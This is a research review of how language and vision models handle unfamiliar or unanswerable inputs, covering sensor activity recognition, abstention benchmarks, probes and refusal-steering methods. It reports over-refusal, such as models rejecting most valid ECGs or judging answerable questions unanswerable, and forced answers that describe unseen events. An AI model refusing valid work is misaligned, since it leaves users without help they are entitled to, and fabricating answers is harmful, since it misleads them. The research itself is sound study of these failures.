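SensorLM matches a day of watch data with text. To recognise an activity, it compares the vector for the sensor data with vectors for sentences such as "Detected a phase of Run" and chooses the label whose sentence is closest. With 20 possible activities, its AUC was 0.84. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which received the readings as text, scored 0.51 and 0.50, about the same as guessing. Their prompt allowed only labels from the list and asked for a reason, so they had to justify these choices.

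Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the model on 20 activities and tested it on nine unfamiliar ones: snowboarding, mountain biking, racquetball, yoga, paddleboarding, badminton, dancing, calisthenics and basketball. The number of examples ranged from 19 for racquetball to 879 for yoga. The model did better on activities that resembled those in training, such as snowboarding, which is similar to skiing. Some names also gave a clue, since "Mountain Bike" contains the training label "Bike".

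The test measured whether the model, given an activity's name, could rank examples of that activity above other examples. It didn't measure whether the model could detect that an activity was new. If a wearer went snowboarding and the list contained only the 20 training activities, the model would still output one of them, probably skiing. The test also didn't require free-text descriptions of the new activities, so it can't show whether the model would add made-up details or express any uncertainty.

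Another experiment suggests how much activity recognition depends on seeing related names in training. Some versions of SensorLM learned only from captions about statistics and trends, such as a falling heart rate, with no activity names. Their AUC on the main activity test was 0.49 to 0.51, about chance, while a simple classifier trained on the same sensor vectors reached 0.76 to 0.79. The vectors therefore contained information about the activity, but the model couldn't connect it with the activity names.

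In *LLaSA*, Imran, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a model that answers questions about motion data from phones and watches. They asked it to choose an activity from a list. The table shows its F1 scores alongside those of two general models that received the readings as text. Vicuna is the language model LLaSA is based on.

| Dataset | Used to train LLaSA | LLaSA | GPT-4o mini | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
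| HHAR | Yes | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| MotionSense | Yes | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Shoaib | Yes | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| UCI-HAR | Yes | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| SHL | No | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The researchers call all five results zero-shot because they didn't train LLaSA to classify activities. But its training included questions such as "What activity was detected?" about data from the first four datasets, so only SHL is a clear test on new data. LLaSA scored lowest on SHL, even though SHL has only five activities and GPT-4o mini did better on it than on any other dataset. The drop therefore probably comes from unfamiliar people, devices or recording conditions. The activities (standing, sitting, walking, running and cycling) were all in the training data, so SHL tests covariate shift, whereas SensorLM's test on new activities is closer to semantic shift.

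Imran and colleagues also recorded ten people with their own phones. Four of the nine activities were absent from training: picking up an object, swirling, stretching and riding a lift. GPT-4o rated the quality of LLaSA's answers at 80 out of 100 on average and Vicuna 13B's at 75. Both averages combine new and familiar activities. The grading prompt told GPT-4o to allow for the difficulties of real-world data, which may explain why the 7-billion-parameter LLaSA scored higher here than the 13-billion-parameter version did on curated recordings (72).

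### Few studies count unrelated text, filler or refusals

None of these six studies gives separate rates for unrelated text, generic filler and refusals. LLaSA's activity test comes closest. It labels a reply "Unclear" if it doesn't contain one of the permitted activities. That category could include a refusal, a sentence about something else, or a sensible answer in different words, such as "going upstairs" instead of "ascend stairs". Imran and colleagues don't report how many replies were labeled "Unclear".

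The number may have been large for the general models. Vicuna's recall on SHL was 7%, although always choosing the same one of the five activities would give an average recall of 20%. Either its choices were systematically wrong or many of its replies didn't contain a permitted label. The general models' low F1 scores in this test may therefore reflect a failure to follow the format as well as to interpret the signal.

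Some evidence suggests that models produce generic filler, but it does not include counts. In a small study of ten questions, participants said that GPT and Vicuna often gave vague analyses, while LLaSA's answers referred more to the sensor patterns. The quality score is designed to penalise replies such as "The person is moving", but it combines vagueness with other faults in a single number.

ECG-LLM's test on heart measurements reports how often a second language model could not find a valid category in the reply. The replies without one are just as mixed, and they also include relevant answers that leave out the measurement in question.

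Exact-match accuracy can hide the difference too. *ELF* lists earlier results in which one of the smallest versions of OpenTSLM scored 1.1%, while another version with the same language model scored 35.5%. A score that close to zero suggests the first version rarely produced a usable answer, but it doesn't show whether the replies were empty, repetitive or about something else.

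## Can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

General vision-language models can often report that an input is unsuitable if the prompt permits it, whereas ECG-LLM produced incoherent text when given random noise. The general models do this very reliably for everyday photographs, but much less reliably for specialised images such as ECGs and galaxies. Researchers have also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs using repeated answers, the model's activations and separate image-text models. These methods need more access to the model or more computation than prompting does, and the few tests on new kinds of question suggest that they transfer poorly.

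### Permission to answer "unknown"

Wang and Nalisnick gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 two tasks. In the first, the models had to sort photographs into ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck", and label anything else "unknown". Of the 3,000 photographs, 1,800 belonged to one of the categories and 1,200 did not. All came from ImageNet, so the two groups didn't differ in style.

In the second task, the models had to classify ECGs as normal or abnormal. They could answer "unknown" if an image didn't look like an ECG or fitted neither category. The test had 500 normal ECGs, 500 abnormal ones and 500 scribbles made by joining random points with lines.

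Recall and precision refer here to the rejection of unsuitable images. The last column is calculated from these.

| Model | Photographs: precision | Recall | F1 | ECGs: precision | Recall | F1 | Real ECGs rejected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 99.1% | 71.8% | 0.833 | 69.8% | 30.8% | 0.426 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 96.4% | 75.7% | 0.848 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.996 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99.3% | 78.2% | 0.875 | 59.8% | 100% | 0.749 | 336 |
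| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.2% | 96.7% | 0.974 | 90.7% | 97.2% | 0.939 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97.6% | 98.6% | 0.981 | 39.8% | 100% | 0.570 | 756 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 97.4% | 0.969 | 36.0% | 100% | 0.529 | 889 |

Three models were nearly perfect on the photographs, but two of those three rejected most of the real ECGs. GPT-4o mini had a recall of 100%, so it rejected all 500 scribbles. Only 36.0% of the images it rejected were scribbles (its precision), so it must have rejected about 500 / 0.360 = 1,389 of the 1,500 images, including about 889 real ECGs. A program that rejected everything would have an F1 score of 0.5, only slightly below GPT-4o mini's 0.529.

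Wang and Nalisnick call this over-rejection, but some of it may be sensible. The prompt allowed "unknown" for an ECG that the model couldn't classify, and a model that can't interpret ECGs should use that option often. Wang and Nalisnick don't report how often the models correctly diagnosed the ECGs they didn't label "unknown". Qwen 2 7B's F1 score of 0.996 therefore shows only that it could distinguish an ECG from a scribble, which is a crude test. It may still have guessed every diagnosis.

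Some of the models were better at rejecting an image when they wrote about it first. When Qwen 2 7B had to output only a label, its recall on the photographs was 21.5%. It rose to 75.7% when the model reasoned first and to 91.7% when it described the image first. GPT-4o mini's recall was about 97% in all three conditions.

The journal version, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026), describes the experiments more modestly, as a "sanity check", but reaches the same main conclusions.

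### Noisy photographs and ambiguous galaxies

An image can also belong to one of the permitted categories but be too unclear to classify. Wang and Nalisnick took 1,000 photographs from the familiar categories and added increasing amounts of noise, blur or other damage. When the prompt asked only for a category, accuracy fell as the damage increased. For example, Llama 3.2 labelled a very noisy photograph of a cat "dog".

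Llama changed its answer to "unknown" when a sentence added to the prompt allowed that answer for very ambiguous images. The models generally answered "unknown" more often as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the images they did label was much higher than without the option. Giving that answer at random would not have raised accuracy, so they must have given it mainly for images they were likely to get wrong.

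Wang and Nalisnick tested the same option on 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo 2, where volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The models had to choose between smooth and round, smooth and cigar-shaped, a disc seen from the side, and a spiral without a central bar. Accuracy fell sharply as the volunteers disagreed more, and letting the models answer "unknown" improved it only slightly.

Some of that fall was unavoidable. The answer key used the volunteers' most common choice, and for the most ambiguous images fewer than half of the volunteers chose it, so a reasonable classification could count as wrong. But a model that could detect the ambiguity should have rejected more of these images and become more accurate on the ones it still classified.

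Wang and Nalisnick attribute the failures on both ECGs and galaxies to a lack of specialist knowledge. If they are right, this lack can make a model reject too much or too little, since GPT-4o mini rejected far too many ECGs while the models made little effective use of rejection on galaxies. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) supports the link between these failures and knowledge. It tested eight ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 models that answered questions about medical images, and the estimates were worst where the models were least accurate. Hiding the right option made accuracy collapse but barely changed the estimated uncertainty.

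### Caption diversity

A rejection prompt gives only a yes-or-no result. To get a continuous score, Wang and Nalisnick had each model describe the same image 20 times, choosing its words partly at random. A separate language model turned each caption into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. For n captions with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the score is

caption diversity = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

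The sum covers every pair of captions, which is 190 pairs for 20 captions. The cosine is close to 1 when two captions have similar meanings. If all 20 captions describe a cat and every pair has a cosine of 0.9, the diversity is 0.1. If ten describe a cat and ten describe a rug, with a cosine of 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between the groups, the diversity rises to 0.42.

Caption diversity increased with image noise in every model. A clear photograph of a cat makes one description much more probable than the others, so repeated sampling gives similar captions. When noise makes several descriptions about equally probable, the sampled captions vary more. Images that a model rejected also had more diverse captions than those it classified, which suggests that caption diversity and rejection reflect the same uncertainty.

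For galaxies, the diversity score stayed flat as the volunteers' disagreement increased. Captions vary only if the model gives some probability to more than one description. If it can't distinguish faint spiral arms from a smooth disc, it may describe every galaxy as a bright centre with a soft glow. A model that output the same generic filler every time would have a diversity of zero. A low score can therefore mean either that the image is clear or that the model lacks the knowledge to detect what is unclear about it.

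Wang and Nalisnick suggest using the score to predict, without labelled answers, whether a rejection prompt will work in a new field. This is plausible, but they tested it in only two fields. Both the score and the prompt worked in one, and neither worked in the other. Checking whether the score rises with ambiguity also requires images already sorted by how ambiguous they are.

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, identified two weaknesses in similar scores. They found that when Qwen2.5-VL misinterpreted an ambiguous image, its repeated answers hardly varied if its internal representation of the image pointed strongly to particular words. They also pointed out that an average distance between answers, such as caption diversity, is above zero even when the answers differ only in wording, as with "a cat on a sofa" and "a kitten on a couch".

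Their alternative adds slight noise to the image before each of ten answers and groups answers with the same meaning. It then calculates

uncertainty = Σ w_k w_k′ d(p_k, p_k′)

where w_k is the share of answers in group k, p_k is a typical answer from that group, d is the difference in meaning, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different groups. If seven answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and the distance is 0.5, the uncertainty is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21. If all ten mean "pouch", it is zero, however they are worded.

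On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge, the score separated Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.702 for semantic entropy, which uses repeated answers to the unaltered image. On images designed to contradict the model's priors, the AUCs were 0.650 and 0.535, respectively. Slightly altering the image clearly helps, but at an AUC of 0.650 the score still separates wrong answers from right ones only weakly.

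### Judging a question and answering it

Models often answer questions that they can identify as unanswerable if asked directly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces VAD-R, a benchmark of 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs, to measure this gap. Half of the questions are unanswerable, usually because the relevant detail is too small or hidden. One prompt contains only the question, and the other first asks whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image, allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply.

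The table shows results for seven of the 11 models they tested.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when answering | Unanswerable questions identified when judging | Answerable questions identified when judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
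| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the clearest case. It judged about 90% of both kinds of question correctly but gave forced answers to 88% of the unanswerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a larger gap between the first two columns, but it also judged 62% of the answerable questions to be unanswerable. Much of its gap therefore came from a general tendency to say "no". Qwen3.6-27B may have had an advantage, because He and Chen used it to check which questions were unanswerable and kept only those it approved with high confidence.

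The models were especially unlikely to decline counting questions. Without the judging prompt, none of the 11 declined more than 13% of the unanswerable ones. A rough count is often useful, so users may want some of the answers the models gave instead, but a reply with an exact number doesn't show that it is an estimate.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, found a similar gap for video. They generated 1,404 pairs of simulated physical scenes, such as falling balls, and made one version of each unanswerable by hiding the outcome, stopping the video early or changing the question. Their score is

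PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false-refusal rate)

The score is zero for a model that always answers and for one that always declines. When the prompt didn't mention declining, the best of 16 models scored 0.292. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the best score was 0.568. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention recall rose from 30% to 83%, while its false-refusal rate rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. The false-refusal rate of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, rose much more, from 2.8% to 25.6%.

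Models detected problems in a question's wording more easily than missing visual evidence. In the scenes with unpredictable motion, Qwen3-VL Instruct declined 82% of questions with a false premise but only 13% of those about a video that stopped early. A model can reject a false premise from the text alone. It could also treat a question about how an unfinished scene ends as a request for a prediction, so some models may have guessed without mistaking the guess for an observation. But that can't explain most of the failures. In samples of wrongly answered questions from six models, 87% to 99% of the answers described events that the video didn't show.

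### Reading answerability from the activations

To find out whether the information is available inside the model even when it answers, He and Chen examined the activations just before the first word of the reply. For each layer, they averaged the activations for answerable and for unanswerable training questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d, scaled to length 1. A new question with activations h gets the score

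z = (h − c) · d / σ

where c is the midpoint between the averages and σ is the spread of the training scores. A positive score means that the activations are more like those for answerable questions.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this score separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 0.92 when the prompt asked for a judgement. The direction learned from that prompt still gave an AUC of 0.90 on activations from the ordinary prompt. The activations therefore contained much the same information under both prompts, although the model declined only 13.3% of the unanswerable questions under the ordinary one. Pramono and colleagues reached an AUC of up to 0.91 when they trained a probe on one kind of physical scene and tested it on another. Probes for Qwen2-Audio's forced answers and Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes for mirages also found usable but mostly weaker signals.

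He and Chen suggest that the information has little effect on the output because training rewards models for giving answers, but they didn't test this explanation. A successful probe shows only that a classifier trained on labelled examples can extract the information, and the classifier may rely on some accidental feature of the test.

They checked for such features by training classifiers on only the image or only the text. On the table questions in TUBench, an earlier benchmark, the image-only classifier was 99.67% accurate. The unanswerable table questions had been created by blanking out cells, so the classifier only needed to detect the blanks. Table questions make up 400 of TUBench's 2,354 questions, and accuracy on the whole benchmark was 60.9%.

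MM-UPD had a different problem, because removing the right option from a question leaves traces in the text. A classifier that received the question and options but no image identified these questions with 99.84% accuracy. It was also 98.1% accurate when the options were incompatible with the question, but that is not a flaw, because recognizing the mismatch doesn't require the image.

VAD-R started with 30,386 generated questions, and filtering kept roughly the third whose wording revealed the least about whether they could be answered. Of the 4,066 unanswerable questions that remained, only 926 passed the check against the image. In the final test set, classifiers given only the text or only the image were about 48% accurate, close to chance. These classifiers were trained and tested on just 300 questions, so weaker cues could remain. A person who checked 100 questions confirmed 93 of the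 annotations.

### Turning the signal into a decision

He and Chen's remedy, Rep2Act, makes the model output a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it writes anything else. A small classifier reads the activations from the later layers, and its estimate is averaged with the probability that the language model gives to each marker:

P(answerable) = α × P(classifier) + (1 − α) × P(language model)

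If the result is below 0.5, the method inserts the "unanswerable" marker, and the model bases the rest of its reply on that marker. During training, an extra loss term rewards the model for writing text that matches the marker.

VAD-R measures how often a model correctly chooses whether to answer a question or decline it, but not whether its answers are right. The remedy raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 56.7% to 86.3% and the 7B version's from 59.3% to 88.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the smaller model to 77.7% at best, about two-thirds of the gain. The remedy also made the smaller model decline 13.3% of answerable questions, up from none. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than one point.

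The gains hardly carried over to other benchmarks. On TUBench, Rep2Act raised the 3B model's share of correct decisions from 53.3% to 56.8%. On UNK-VQA, the share rose from 50.6% to 55.4%, but a program that declined every question would score 53.8%. VAD-R's unanswerable questions mostly concern small or hidden details in photographs, whereas TUBench includes geometry problems and computer code. The direction that He and Chen found may therefore represent whether a detail is visible rather than whether a question is answerable in general.

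### Checking the match between image and question

A different approach uses a second model to measure how well the image and question fit together. Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, used Structure-CLIP, a version of CLIP that is better at distinguishing sentences with similar structures. For a multiple-choice question, it encodes the image as a vector v and the question with each option as a vector sᵢ. CLIP-UP then multiplies them element by element:

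uᵢ = v ⊙ sᵢ

Adding up the elements of uᵢ would give the usual similarity score, but the full vector retains more detail. The vector for a correct option should show a good match, and all the vectors should show poor matches when no option is correct. A trained linear layer turns the vectors into one extra input for the vision-language model, whose own weights stay the same.

With CLIP-UP, the vision-language model therefore still receives every input, including unsuitable ones, and either answers or declines. Vardi and colleagues trained the linear layer on about 700 pairs of answerable and unanswerable multiple-choice questions, and a second layer on 650 pairs of open-ended ones.

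The table shows results on MM-UPD, averaged over its three kinds of unanswerable question. The first number in each pair is for a prompt with an instruction to decline when necessary, and the second is for CLIP-UP.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions declined | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.9% → 59.7% | 43.6% → 80.3% | 31.4% → 51.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 75.8% → 61.0% | 50.3% → 87.8% | 39.0% → 54.1% |
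| InternVL3-8B | 86.4% → 84.1% | 80.2% → 91.0% | 70.4% → 77.6% |
| Ovis2-16B | 87.0% → 83.5% | 80.2% → 91.6% | 71.7% → 77.9% |

The stronger models gained six to seven points in dual accuracy and lost two to four points on answerable questions. Both changes were larger for the weaker models. Fine-tuning parts of the vision-language model as well reduced these losses, but that gives up the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

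The contribution of the comparison between image and text is less clear. When Vardi and colleagues replaced it with a constant signal, LLaVA's dual accuracy was still 45.3%, compared with 51.2% for the full method and 0.1% for the original model and prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from an extra input that was the same for every question, which probably works much like an instruction that lets the model decline to answer. Using ordinary CLIP instead of Structure-CLIP for the comparison gave 39.0%, less than with the constant signal.

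The number of options in the missing-option questions may also give CLIP-UP an unintended clue. CLIP-UP always uses four slots for options and fills empty ones with the vector for an empty text. Removing the correct option adds an empty slot, so the linear layer could learn that questions with fewer options are more likely to be unanswerable. This would fit He and Chen's finding that the text alone is enough to identify these questions.

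CLIP-UP's results were weaker on open-ended questions, which have no options to compare. On RGQA, a benchmark of paired open-ended questions, LLaVA declined to answer 77.1% of the unanswerable questions with CLIP-UP, up from 11.1% without it, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.4% to 39.7%. InternVL3-8B's dual accuracy was 38.4% with CLIP-UP, only slightly higher than the 35.9% it reached with an instruction in the prompt. Vardi and colleagues don't expect the method to help with a general question such as "What is in this image?", which fits almost any picture.

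### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Extra work for each input | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection prompt | Ordinary use | None | None |
| Caption diversity | Ordinary use with random sampling | 20 captions and a sentence encoder | None for the score, some to choose a cut-off |
| Visual semantic entropy | Ordinary use with random sampling | 10 answers to altered images and a model that compares meanings | None for the score, some to choose a cut-off |
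| Probe | Activations | Almost none | 1,226 questions in VAD-R |
| CLIP-UP | Weights, to train the new layer and add its output | One pass through Structure-CLIP | 650 to 700 question pairs |
| Rep2Act | Weights and activations | A short marker and a small classifier | 1,226 questions from VAD-R and 3,406 from other datasets |

Only the first three are available to someone who uses a closed model through its ordinary interface. The rejection prompt takes the least effort and requires no training, but the ECG results show that it needs to be checked for false refusals on images from the same field that are known to be valid.

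He and Chen compared several detectors on the same questions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On VAD-R, semantic entropy from ten sampled answers classified 69.0% of the questions correctly. A classifier trained on the model's scores for its first output token reached 80.7%, and Rep2Act reached 87.3%. On TUBench, the same three detectors reached 52.7%, 50.3% and 54.2%, all close to guessing. The classifier and Rep2Act were trained on VAD-R's photographs, so TUBench's tables, code and geometry problems were out-of-distribution for these detectors too.

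## Can training or steering correct the balance between answering and refusing?

Training and steering can easily make a vision-language model refuse more often. In one experiment, half an hour of fine-tuning raised a small model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 14% to 88%. Showing that the extra refusals are for the right questions is much harder, and some studies don't test the model on comparable questions that it should answer. In studies that do, the better methods help the model distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones to some extent, but most of the improvement disappears on an unfamiliar benchmark.

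### The same questions with different instructions

In October 2026, Suresh and colleagues tested InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images from MoHoBench. They kept the questions fixed and varied the instructions, the training and the models' activations. A judge model classified each reply as an attempted answer or as a refusal that cited insufficient evidence, safety or no clear reason. It also flagged mixed replies, which contain both refusal language and an attempt to answer.

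One instruction was for the model to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence. A more general instruction, which gave no reasons for refusing, was to refuse questions that "should not be answered". The safety instruction was to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. It served as a control because all the questions were harmless. The table shows refusal rates.

| Instruction and position | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
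|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence, before the question | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Evidence, after the question | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| General, before the question | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| General, after the question | 47.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |
| Safety, before the question | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Safety, after the question | 24.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |

The safety instruction had little effect on the two larger models, so adding text alone doesn't explain the other increases. But it nearly doubled the refusal rate of InternVL3-2B, the smallest model. When the instruction came before the question, only 12 of that model's 244 refusals cited safety, so the model may have responded partly to the word "refuse".

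Placing the evidence instruction before the question also raised the share of refusals that cited insufficient evidence, from 62–71% without an instruction to 77–86%.

However, moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model answered or refused in 14% to 24% of cases. The order of the prompt doesn't affect whether the image contains the evidence, so these changes must have another cause. Total refusal rates can hide these changes. For example, putting the safety instruction before the question lowered Qwen's refusal rate by only 1.6 points, but 6.3% of its replies changed from an answer to a refusal and 7.9% changed the other way.

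It is also unclear whether some of the extra refusals are useful. With the evidence instruction before the question, InternVL3-8B refused 52% of the subjective and philosophical questions, up from 3%. These questions account for 43% of its extra refusals, and they are the ones where answering is least clearly a mistake.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples in four ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, SimPO and ORPO. SimPO, like DPO, uses pairs of better and worse replies, while ORPO combines such pairs with supervised training. The table gives refusal rates without any instruction, with the share of mixed replies in brackets.

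| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (1.6%) | 34.7% (2.4%) |
| Supervised | 87.7% (27.9%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (2.1%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (1.7%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

After supervised fine-tuning, all but three of the 2,456 refusals cited insufficient evidence, but the models may have learned the wording of the examples rather than how to recognize when evidence is insufficient. More than a quarter of InternVL3-2B's replies both refused and tried to answer. In MoHoBench's own experiment, supervised fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasons for refusing much worse, so the results probably depend heavily on the training examples and on how the judge scores the reasons.

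To check for side effects, the researchers asked the fine-tuned models to explain what was in 176 images and to answer 650 MMMU questions. None of the models refused to explain an image, and MMMU accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, with no change clearly different from zero. Neither test can rule out false refusals of ordinary questions. A request to describe an image is easy to distinguish from a question about one detail, so a model could learn to decline every question about a detail and still describe every image. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching answerable questions.

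Retraining Whisper worked better when the data included spoken versions of its stock phrases. The equivalent for images would be to train and test on answerable and unanswerable questions about the same pictures.

### A direction for refusal

Their third method leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers recorded activations for unanswerable questions that the model had refused and for others that it had answered, matched by type of question. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction v, and added it to the activations h at one layer:

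h′ = h + αv / |v|

Here α sets the strength of the steering. Steering raised the refusal rate in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. The researchers also tried a random direction and a direction made from shuffled labels in two prompt conditions, and neither reliably raised the rate. The steered models still described every image, and their accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point.

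The direction comes only from unanswerable questions, so it represents the difference between those the model tends to refuse and those it tends to answer. This may not be the same as the difference between unanswerable and answerable questions. Steering along this direction might also increase false refusals, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

### How Dr. No finds and strengthens features

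Hasanov and colleagues used both kinds of question to develop Dr. No, their steering method from November 2026. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

Here aⱼ is the activity of feature j, dⱼ is its direction among the activations, and b is a constant. The dictionary for each layer of LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, the main model they tested, has 32,768 features, and most are inactive for any one input. The method has five steps:

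1. Take 5,000 answerable questions from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Make 20,000 unanswerable ones by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right option. Include "Unanswerable" as an option in every question.
2. Keep the unanswerable questions that the model declines and the answerable ones that it gets right.
3. Find the three features whose activity is most characteristic of declining and the three most characteristic of answering.
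4. Add up the directions of the first three, subtract those of the other three, and multiply the result by a strength α.
5. Add this vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes the prompt, before it generates any of its reply.

A gate adjusts the strength for each input. If u is the average activity of the three abstention features, the vector is multiplied by

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

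The threshold τ is halfway between the average u for declined questions and the average for answered ones, and T is a quarter of the difference between those averages. A typical declined question therefore gets 88% of the full strength and a typical answered one gets 12%, so the method mostly amplifies an existing tendency to decline.

### Is Dr. No better than refusing at random?

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No made LLaVA decline more unanswerable questions but also answer fewer questions correctly. For comparison, a program that replaced a random share s of the original model's answers with "Unanswerable" would answer 37.5% × (1 − s) of the answerable questions correctly and decline 33.2% + 66.8% × s of the unanswerable ones. For each method, the last column shows the share of unanswerable questions this program would decline if it matched the method's accuracy on answerable questions.

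| Method | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined | Harmonic mean | Declined by random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| Reject answers with low probability | 32.1% | 42.4% | 36.5% | 42.8% |
| Ask the model whether its answer is right | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 45.8% |
| Steer without a feature dictionary | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% | 41.0% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% | 43.9% |

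Dr. No declined 6.4 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than random refusal would have, whereas rejecting low-probability answers did no better than chance. Steering with random features gave almost no improvement over the original model.

The advantage over simpler methods is small, though. Steering without the dictionary scored within Dr. No's margin of error. Hasanov and colleagues also tried adding a fixed bonus to the score of the "Unanswerable" option, and one strength gave a harmonic mean of 38.0%, although they had not selected that strength before the test. The bonus is the same for every question, so it changes the model's answer only when "Unanswerable" was already a close second, and it can't teach the model to recognise unanswerable questions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from lowering the threshold for declining.

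The paper also reports that Dr. No raised the harmonic mean from 34.8% to 38.4% when the option was reworded to "The image does not provide enough information". However, the accuracies printed beside these figures give a harmonic mean that falls from 38.4% to 36.4%. If the accuracies are right, the new wording alone worked about as well as steering, and adding Dr. No made the model refuse too much.

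### Results on MM-UPD and text

The table shows dual accuracy on MM-UPD.

| Method | Right option missing | Incompatible options | Incompatible image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% | 38.4% |
| Instruction to decline | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| Reject answers with low probability | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% | 48.1% |
| Dr. No | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% | 44.4% |
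| Dr. No with the instruction | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% | 49.2% |

Dr. No lowered accuracy on the solvable questions by only about one point, so it didn't make the model refuse indiscriminately. But on average, simple rejection did better than Dr. No alone. Dr. No combined with the instruction did better than simple rejection, but the difference was within the margin of error. On UNK-VQA, the same combination reduced accuracy on answerable questions to 4.0%. The best layer and strength also differed between the two benchmarks.

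The method helped least in absolute terms with incompatible images, where the original model was already strongest, but it fell furthest behind simple rejection when the right option was missing. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that different causes of unanswerability need different signals. A quarter of the unanswerable questions used to find the features had their right option removed, but the filtering in step 2 may also have discarded many of these, because it keeps only unanswerable questions that the model already declines.

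They repeated the procedure for text-only reasoning, using Qwen3.5-2B and a separate set of unanswerable mathematics problems. On three mathematics tests from AbstentionBench, abstention rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, and accuracy on answerable problems fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. The harmonic mean of these two scores was 77.6%, compared with 76.1% for the best rejection method. On MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several passages, the harmonic mean fell from 61.1% to 59.9%. The procedure therefore works for some text tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that features found with images transfer to text.

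### Making the representation less sensitive to shift

A different kind of training aims to keep answers right when the input looks unfamiliar. Oh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*, start from the objective

maximise I(Z, Y) − βI(Z, X)

X is the image and question, Y is the right answer, Z is the model's internal representation and I is mutual information. The first term rewards information that helps predict the answer. The second penalises information about the input, so the model should discard details such as the brightness of a photograph when they don't affect the answer.

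These quantities can't be computed directly, so the researchers optimise a bound instead. After the 24th of the language model's 32 layers, a small network turns each token's vector into means μ and variances σ². The model samples a new vector from this distribution and averages it with the original one. The usual training loss then gets an extra penalty, multiplied by β, which for each component is

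½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A component with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and incurs no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 carries precise information and incurs a penalty of 3.8. Training therefore favors keeping precise information only where it improves the answers. This version compares every component with a fixed normal distribution, while another version learns the distribution's mean and variance.

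The main tests used LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model. The researchers altered a set of questions about everyday photographs in 27 ways: nine changed the image, nine the text and nine both. They also used three sets of unusual questions from real users. GPT-4o scored the answers, with higher scores being better.

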